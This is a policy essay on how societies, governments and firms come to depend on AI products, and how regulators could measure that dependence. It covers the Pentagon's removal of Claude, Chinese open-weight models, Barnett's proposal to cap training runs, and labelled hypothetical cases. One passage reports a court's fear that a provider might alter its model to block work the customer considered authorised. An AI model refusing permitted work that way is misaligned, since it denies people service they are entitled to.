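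Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline fell on 2 September.

The Pentagon had signed similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, so it had alternatives. But press reports in February described Claude as the only advanced model then running on its classified networks, and one official predicted that removing it would be very painful. On 25 September, three weeks after the deadline, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon could "continue to remove" Claude. The removal was apparently unfinished, though the lawsuits may have slowed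 it as much as any technical difficulty.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was considering seeking further review.

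For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors can still use Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies have had access to Claude through the discount deal that the General Services Administration expanded in 2026, so the wider federal break with Anthropic did not last.

The dispute shows that a very large customer can decide to drop an AI provider despite workplace lock-in. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because the Pentagon was choosing its own supplier and wanted fewer limits on AI. It planned to replace Claude with other AI systems, so it did not have to persuade anyone to work without AI.

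### Chinese models in American companies

Nobody has yet made American companies give up Chinese AI models, but two House committee chairs warned in November 2026 that it could soon become difficult. The title of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes companies as at risk of becoming "Addicted". The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

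In the foreword, the chairs write that replacing Chinese AI models "can take months of work" (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). They also describe removals that took several years and cost taxpayers billions, but as a pattern they saw in earlier Chinese hardware. A House committee warned about telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the chairs' warning as a prediction that removing the AI models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

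A single company could plausibly replace an AI model within months, since it wouldn't have to replace equipment on towers. Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). To replace Qwen, Airbnb would have to adapt another model to its own records and test it on the same kinds of requests. Removing such models from the whole economy could take much longer, because developers modify and rename them and build them into other products, so many companies may not know they have one.

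The chairs also warn that the Chinese developers are losing money to win customers and have begun to tighten their licences. The model of switching costs predicts this pattern of low opening prices. But Airbnb's models already run on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The two companies would depend on one mainly for future versions.

The lack of a good substitute may matter more. The committees found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones at the price and performance companies wanted, and recommended building one. A ban before one exists would leave companies paying more or using weaker models, which would give them good reason to lobby against it.

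### Barnett on losing the option of restraint

These governments and companies were dealing with existing products. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still stop the development of more dangerous AI if they decided they had to. He lists 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so, including the spread of untracked computer chips, cheaper training methods and the release of a dangerous model. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

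Societal dependence is one of the six he rates difficult. In his scheme, dependence and AI companies' political influence worsen each other's effects. A company with more users has more people to appeal to, and one with more influence can oppose rules that would limit its growth.

The ratings are Barnett's judgment, and he offers no measurements of dependence to support them. The cases above suggest that dependence on a single product is often reversible, given a few months and a substitute. They don't contradict his rating, which is about dependence on AI as a whole.

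His proposed solution is to restrict training but leave existing models in use. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large groups of AI chips into data centres they could monitor, and check that other countries did the same. Training is also easier to police than use, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

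The people who protested over GPT-4o might have welcomed a limit on training, since they objected to an upgrade. But the limit would not have guaranteed that they could keep their model, because a provider can still retire an old model to save money.

Barnett acknowledges that the reply has technical limits. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, governments must also control who runs it, so users could still lose access. Deleting the model would not be enough, because no one can prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Countries that did not trust the monitoring might also insist on switching chips off altogether.

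Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor, so ordinary-looking systems could qualify. The House committees' chairs cite an American developer's finding that a new Chinese open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. That model may not meet Barnett's definition, but it shows there may be little time to use his reply.

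### Investors and firms that expect better models

Barnett concedes that companies build data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Leaving existing models in use therefore only partly protects investors in those data centres.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and lasts five years. Its owners expect it to earn $3 billion a year after running costs: $1.8 billion from demand for today's models and $1.2 billion from customers that better models would attract. Without a freeze on model progress, it earns $15 billion over its life, a profit of $5 billion. If a government imposes a freeze on the day the data centre opens, it earns $9 billion and loses $1 billion. The freeze leaves the owners $6 billion worse off, even though users keep everything they already had.

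The owners could lose more than that if the leading provider can no longer improve its model, because rivals may then catch up and cut their prices. Lower prices would benefit customers but not the investors who had paid for the provider's lead.

Some customers would object too. An insurer might stop training junior claims staff because it expects next year's model to handle the difficult cases. If that model is never released, the insurer will have no model or trained staff to handle them. Existing systems would also go out of date as laws, software and medical advice changed. Barnett would allow smaller or narrower training runs, which could supply many of these updates, but they would do little for a firm that had planned on a much more capable model.

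Patients with incurable diseases have a different kind of claim. They may reasonably hope that a better model will find a treatment, and a training limit could delay it. They don't depend on AI in the sense used here, because they have never had the treatment they would lose. A government would have to weigh their loss against the danger it wanted to avoid.

Barnett's reply would therefore probably calm most ordinary users, but not the companies and investors with the most money to spend on politics. Manufacturers led the opposition to the nicotine limit, although smokers could have kept buying cigarettes. Governments could reduce this opposition by compensating owners, as Congress did with tobacco growers when it ended their quotas, or by announcing a limit before investors pay for the next generation of data centres.

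## Markers regulators could watch

To announce a limit early or compensate the people it will hurt, a government has to notice dependence while it is still growing. A marker is a measurable sign that dependence on a product, or the political use of that dependence, is growing. The twelve markers below follow from the earlier cases. Four concern personal use, four workplaces and four politics.

A marker is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a fifth of people say they would find it hard to spend a month without a chatbot, a regulator should ask the same question about maps and music apps before drawing a conclusion. Snowdon made a similar complaint about research on tobacco tactics.

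### Personal use

In a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, one in five children who used AI said it would be hard to go a month without it. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, about a fifth of whom preferred chatting only with AI over real people. Both surveys rely on children's own reports.

| Marker | Precedent | How to measure it | Who holds the data | Latest reading for AI | Possible false alarm |
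|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to cut down | Smokers who tried to quit and failed | Ask a random sample who tried to use less, and whether they were using less a month later | Users, with providers' logs as a check | Missing, apart from forum posts by people who struggled | A deadline sends people back to a useful tool |
| Distress when access ends | Nicotine withdrawal; protests over GPT-4o | Question the same users before, during and after an outage or a model's removal | Users; providers know who lost access | One in five child users expect a month without AI to be hard; observed distress is missing | Annoyance at losing something useful |
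| Use that displaces human contact | Heavier ChatGPT users in the OpenAI and MIT trial spent less time with people | Help a random group to cut down, and see whether they spend more time with others | Researchers; providers | About a fifth of the Chinese minors surveyed preferred chatting only with AI | Lonely people turn to chatbots |
| Design changes tested for retention | Cigarette makers' work on nicotine levels | Compare test results with the versions the company released | Providers only | Missing | A better product also keeps its users |

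Failed attempts to cut down are probably the most useful of these markers, because heavy users who are content with their use won't have tried to cut down. A statistics office could measure them cheaply by adding two questions to an existing health survey: whether people had tried in the past year to use a chatbot less, and whether they were still using it less a month later. Retention tests would reveal more about a company's intentions, but outsiders cannot run them.

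### Workplaces

| Marker | Precedent | How to measure it | Who holds the data | Latest reading for AI | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to replace a provider | IBM's failure to draw users away from Windows | Collect staff hours, days and invoices from a real or trial switch | Customers; some financial regulators | The Pentagon was still removing Claude after its 180-day deadline; figures for ordinary firms are missing | Lawsuits or slow purchasing rules cause the delay |
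| Performance in drills without AI | Polish doctors found fewer growths when they worked without their AI tool | Compare a day without AI with results from before the tool arrived | Employers | Missing for routine drills; a Norwegian trial found no significant loss | Anyone slows down without a good tool |
| Loss of trained staff | None in the tobacco record | Count the staff who have done the task unaided in the past six months | Employers; professional bodies | Missing | The task itself is disappearing |
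| Price rises without departures | Microsoft's steady Windows prices despite almost free Linux | Track renewal prices and the share of customers who leave | Providers; large buyers | OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their $1 federal prices in 2026; departures are missing | The product improved, or rivals' prices rose too |

A drill can measure lost skill only if the employer can estimate how its workers would have done had they never used the AI tool. The employer can base that estimate on records kept before the tool arrived, or on the results of colleagues who never used it. An employer with neither will learn only that work slows down without AI. The easiest time to prepare is therefore the month before the AI system is introduced.

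### Politics

The clearest political example is the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition in California, which wanted age checks and stronger safeguards for under-18s. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays a *San Francisco Standard* report that several people involved had not known that OpenAI was paying for their campaign. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the coalition's bill. If the reports are right, parents' groups supported a company's campaign without knowing it, as many members of the National Smokers Alliance probably did.

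| Marker | Precedent | How to measure it | Who holds the data | Latest reading for AI | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed funding of user groups | The National Smokers Alliance | Compare a group's donors with what it tells its members | Providers; the groups; some tax and lobbying records | Members of one coalition reportedly did not know that OpenAI funded it | The group would have taken the same position anyway |
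| Public bodies relying on a provider's money or free service | Attorneys general who asked for a smaller bond for Philip Morris | Calculate the industry's share of revenue and the cost of replacing a free service | Public budgets and contracts | In 2024 data centres supplied between under 1 and 31 per cent of revenue in five Virginia localities | Officials may regulate a large taxpayer anyway |
| Dependence as a stated reason not to regulate | The FDA's 1996 argument against a cigarette ban | Count the argument in hearings, consultations and official decisions | Public records | Missing | The argument may be true |
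| Campaigns through the product | Uber in 2015 and TikTok in 2024 | Record political notices in the app, and ask chatbots about bills that affect their makers | Anyone with an account; providers | Missing | A neutral notice about a change in the service |

Companies can do most of these things legally, and officials who say that people depend on a product may be right. The political markers are therefore reasons to check the personal and workplace ones. If a minister says that hospitals cannot manage without an AI system, regulators should find out whether any hospital has tried working without it.

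### What authorities already collect

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Its questions come closer to the personal markers than any other official demand in the United States. The *Order to File a Special Report* requires monthly figures back to January 2022 for the minutes people spend on each product, by age group, including the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles. These figures are much more useful than an average. If the median user of an app spends 10 minutes a day on it and the user at the 95th percentile spends five hours, the average might be 40 minutes, which describes neither user.

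The order also requires companies to identify features that were meant to lengthen conversations or did so, and to explain how they link time spent to revenue. Companies must list the safety measures they considered before release and explain why they rejected any of them. Truthful answers would show whether a company knowingly chose retention over its users' interests. The public may see little of this information, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or without names.

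The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected the FTC's chatbot inquiry to lay the groundwork for policy or enforcement. In June 2026 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the report was still to come and could give legislators evidence in a debate that relied on anecdotes, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). He told MLex (2026) that he had kept the list of companies short because he did not want to describe an industry that had already changed. A similar FTC study of social media ran from December 2020 to September 2024. Just Security noted that by August 2026 the chatbot inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency is also investigating those companies over wider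 risks from AI.

California will collect much less. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. From July 2027 operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports may include "only" the number of times an operator referred users to crisis services and its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, so the office will not learn how many people struggle to stop using the chatbots. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required regular independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive use, but the final law does neither. In September 2026 the governor signed further laws that limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and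 banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Operators will probably have to record session lengths to obey such a limit, and the state could ask for those records.

China regulates dependence directly. Its rules on AI services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not flatter users to the point of emotional dependence or obstruct users who want to leave. Providers must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt.

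Chinese providers must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how many people use the service, how long they spend on it and how old they are, and provincial officials review it every year. Just Security points out that it does not score emotional dependence separately. Officials will therefore have to infer dependence from hours of use, which are a poor guide. But providers must warn any user who shows signs of excessive dependence, so they need some way to detect it. If officials asked for the detection rates, these would be the first large official measure of dependence on chatbots.

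The most developed workplace indicators come from finance. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published non-binding advice on monitoring banks' use of AI. FSB (2025) lists direct and proxy indicators and examines financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers. It considers how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could find a substitute. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption* notes that many authorities are at an early stage, have no agreed definition of AI and struggle to judge which AI services are critical.

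European law already requires some of this information. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For services that support important functions, a firm must record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether it has an exit plan and what would happen if the service stopped. National authorities collect the registers. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The registers may understate reliance on AI providers, because a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may appear mainly as a customer of Amazon.

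Another European law, the Data Act, has required cloud providers since September 2025 to let customers leave with their data, normally after no more than two months' notice and a 30-day transition. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The Act probably covers many AI services sold through the cloud. It should make switching cheaper and easier, but it does not require providers to report how many customers leave, so regulators may not find out whether it works.

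Outside finance, none of these schemes collects drill results or counts trained staff. None records whether users say they have tried and failed to cut down.

### Why internal research matters

Providers are likely to see dependence before anyone else, because they hold the usage records and run the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of tobacco to argue that governments should require openness early. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of academics in 2024 for advice on regulating the most advanced AI models, and the report was their response.

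Cigarette companies lobbied for the mild 1965 pack warning while withholding their own research. They also opposed stronger state proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that stronger warnings could have had a greater effect on smoking.

The claim about warnings is hard to test, since an addicted smoker may see a skull on the pack and smoke anyway. The argument about information is stronger, because the officials who wrote the weak warning did not have the evidence in the companies' files. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. Many AI companies have called for openness and published safety frameworks, and Bommasani and colleagues write that only time will show whether the companies live up to them. They also warn that openness is not enough,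 because a company can publish accurate figures and still mislead people about what the figures mean. They want outsiders to check companies' claims.

They argue that disclosure would also protect responsible companies from lawsuits. On dependence, the record so far suggests the opposite. OpenAI voluntarily published its research with MIT, and Florida then cited the results against it in court. If disclosure stays voluntary, a cautious lawyer may advise a provider not to study dependence, so that there are no results to cite. A reporting duty on every large provider would remove most of the disadvantage of disclosing.

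Such a duty could cover the personal markers for which only providers have data. Each year a provider would report use at several percentiles, a random sample of users' answers to standard survey questions, and every retention test in which the version that kept people longer also did worse on well-being. An auditor would check the figures against the raw data. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harm after release, like those for the side effects of medicines. Doctors could use it to report patients who cannot stop using a chatbot. Reports would rise with press coverage as well as with harm, so the system would be better at revealing new problems than at measuring their size.

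A reporting duty covers only questions that officials have thought of, so a regulator could also require companies to keep documents that might answer later ones. Philip Morris deleted e-mail despite a court order, and a fine could not recover it. An AI provider could have to keep its tests of user retention, and staff messages about them, for perhaps ten years. This would not help if a company avoided creating a record, as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised its researchers to do with some sensitive data. The regulator therefore has to specify what companies must measure as well as what they must keep.

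Employees can tell a regulator where to look. A former employee's tip led the FDA to the patent for the high-nicotine tobacco Y-1. California's SB 53 protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, such as a model that could help kill dozens of people. It would probably not protect an employee who reported that a tenth of users cannot cut down their use. General whistleblower rules might not either, because such a finding need not involve a breach of law. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who report evidence of serious dependence.

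### An invented companion app

Imagine a companion app with 2 million adult users. A regulator surveys 2,000 of them at random and finds that 600 tried to use the app less in the past year, but 360 of those were back at their old level within a month. So 18 per cent of users, or roughly 360,000 people, tried and failed to cut down, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. When the regulator asks the same questions about a popular music app, the figure is 4 per cent.

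The regulator then obtains the company's retention tests. In one, half of the users received a plain goodbye when they left, and the other half a message asking them to stay. The message raised daily use by 8 per cent. It also raised, from 15 to 21 per cent, the share of users who wanted to use the app less. The company gave the message to everyone. But a third marker looks normal, because users see their friends as often as similar people who do not have the app.

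The regulator can combine these results by multiplying odds. Suppose it starts by thinking that one in ten apps like this causes serious dependence. Suppose also that each warning sign is three times as likely to appear in a harmful app as in a harmless one. The odds start at 1 to 9. The survey raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent, and the retention test raises them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. If normal friendships are half as likely among users of a harmful app as among users of a harmless one, finding them lowers the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. This method is reasonable only if the markers are largely independent. A second survey about cutting down would not meet that condition, because it would mostly count the same people again.

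A one-in-three probability that the dependence is real is too low to justify a drastic measure but high enough to justify a modest one. A measure is worth taking when that probability is above F / (F + L), where L is the value of the harm it would prevent if the dependence is real and F is what it would waste if it is not.

| Measure | Waste if the alarm is false (F) | Harm prevented if it is real (L) | Probability needed |
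|---|---|---|---|
| Require plain goodbyes | $1 million | $9 million | 10 per cent |
| Suspend the app | $60 million | $20 million | 75 per cent |

Suspension prevents more harm, but it takes a companion away from every contented user. The regulator should therefore require plain goodbyes and leave the app on sale. It could also make the company offer daily limits to a random half of its heavy users and publish the results after six months. If those users set limits and keep them, the case for offering limits to everyone becomes much stronger. Bommasani and colleagues note that seat belts similarly made cars safer without stopping anyone from driving, yet 65 per cent of Americans opposed compulsory seat belt laws in a 1984 poll.

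### An invented hospital and its AI supplier

A hypothetical hospital receives 400 scans a day. It once had 14 doctors who each read about 30 a day. With an AI system each doctor can read 60, and over several years the hospital has let its staff shrink to seven doctors.

In a one-day drill without AI, the seven doctors read 210 scans, or 30 each, and miss no more problems than doctors did before the system arrived. They have kept their skill, but the hospital no longer has enough doctors to do its work without AI. During an outage, it could still read the urgent scans, which number about 150 a day. The backlog of other scans would grow by 190 a day, reaching 1,900 after ten working days.

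At renewal, the supplier raises the hospital's price from $200,000 to $270,000 a year. An equally good rival charges $200,000, but switching would take nine months and cost $300,000. The rival's lower price would save the hospital only $210,000 over a three-year contract, so it stays. In this case, a price rise without a departure correctly indicates dependence, because the hospital would have left if switching had cost less.

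None of this justifies making the hospital give up AI, which lets seven doctors do the work of 14. A health regulator could require an annual drill and an agreement with neighbouring hospitals to share doctors during an outage. It could also require the supplier to hand over the hospital's records and settings in a form a rival can use. If that reduced the switching cost to $150,000, the hospital would gain $60,000 by leaving. The supplier would then have to limit its price rise to about $50,000 a year to keep the hospital.

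If the hospital's AI system later proved dangerous, borrowed doctors and a tested plan would also let officials suspend it for two weeks without leaving patients' scans unread for months. If the same supplier gave the health ministry free software, a body that did not use that software should decide whether to suspend the system.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

China's new rules show how a warning about dependence can lead companies to do more than the law requires. The country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. In early July the companies behind both apps announced that they would shut down user-created personas, and they did so about ten days later. Just Security reported that some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing what they regarded as a lover. Some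 parents were relieved. The rules do not ban personas for adults, but they do not make clear what counts as continuing emotional interaction, so removing the feature was safest for the companies. Fines reach only about $30,000, but officials can also suspend a service.

The shutdown may not have reduced dependence. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed Doubao users to a separate companion app, and smaller services kept running. Someone who lost a persona they had relied on every night could build another elsewhere.

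In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns American legislators against a similar overreaction. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include technology companies. She argues that many of the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills that state legislators had introduced copy measures that failed on social media, such as blanket bans. She prefers openness, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. A June 2026 study cited by Just Security supports part of her concern. Nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and about 92 per cent of those found it helpful. A ban would take this advice away from many people who might have no one else to ask, although these figures do not show that the advice was good.

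The harms of delay are easier to overlook, because nobody complains about a rule that does not exist. If the number of people who failed to cut down on the invented app doubled each year from 360,000, it would reach 1.44 million after a two-year delay. Some losses also take longer to repair than to cause. A hospital can stop hiring scan readers in a month, but training a new one takes years.

Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar delay in internet security. Experts were warning about weak security in the 1970s, when the network was small. In 1988 a student's program spread by itself to between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Officials prosecuted the student but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which remained as the internet grew.

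A regulator can reduce both kinds of error by deciding in advance what steps each reading will trigger. It might announce that a hospital must make a backup plan if its drill shortfall exceeds 30 per cent, and that a companion app must test limits if there are two warning signs from separate sources. Companies would know what to expect, and officials would find it harder to explain away a popular provider's bad reading. Each step could expire after two years unless new readings supported it. The thresholds will sometimes be wrong, especially the first ones, because most of the readings they depend on do not yet exist.
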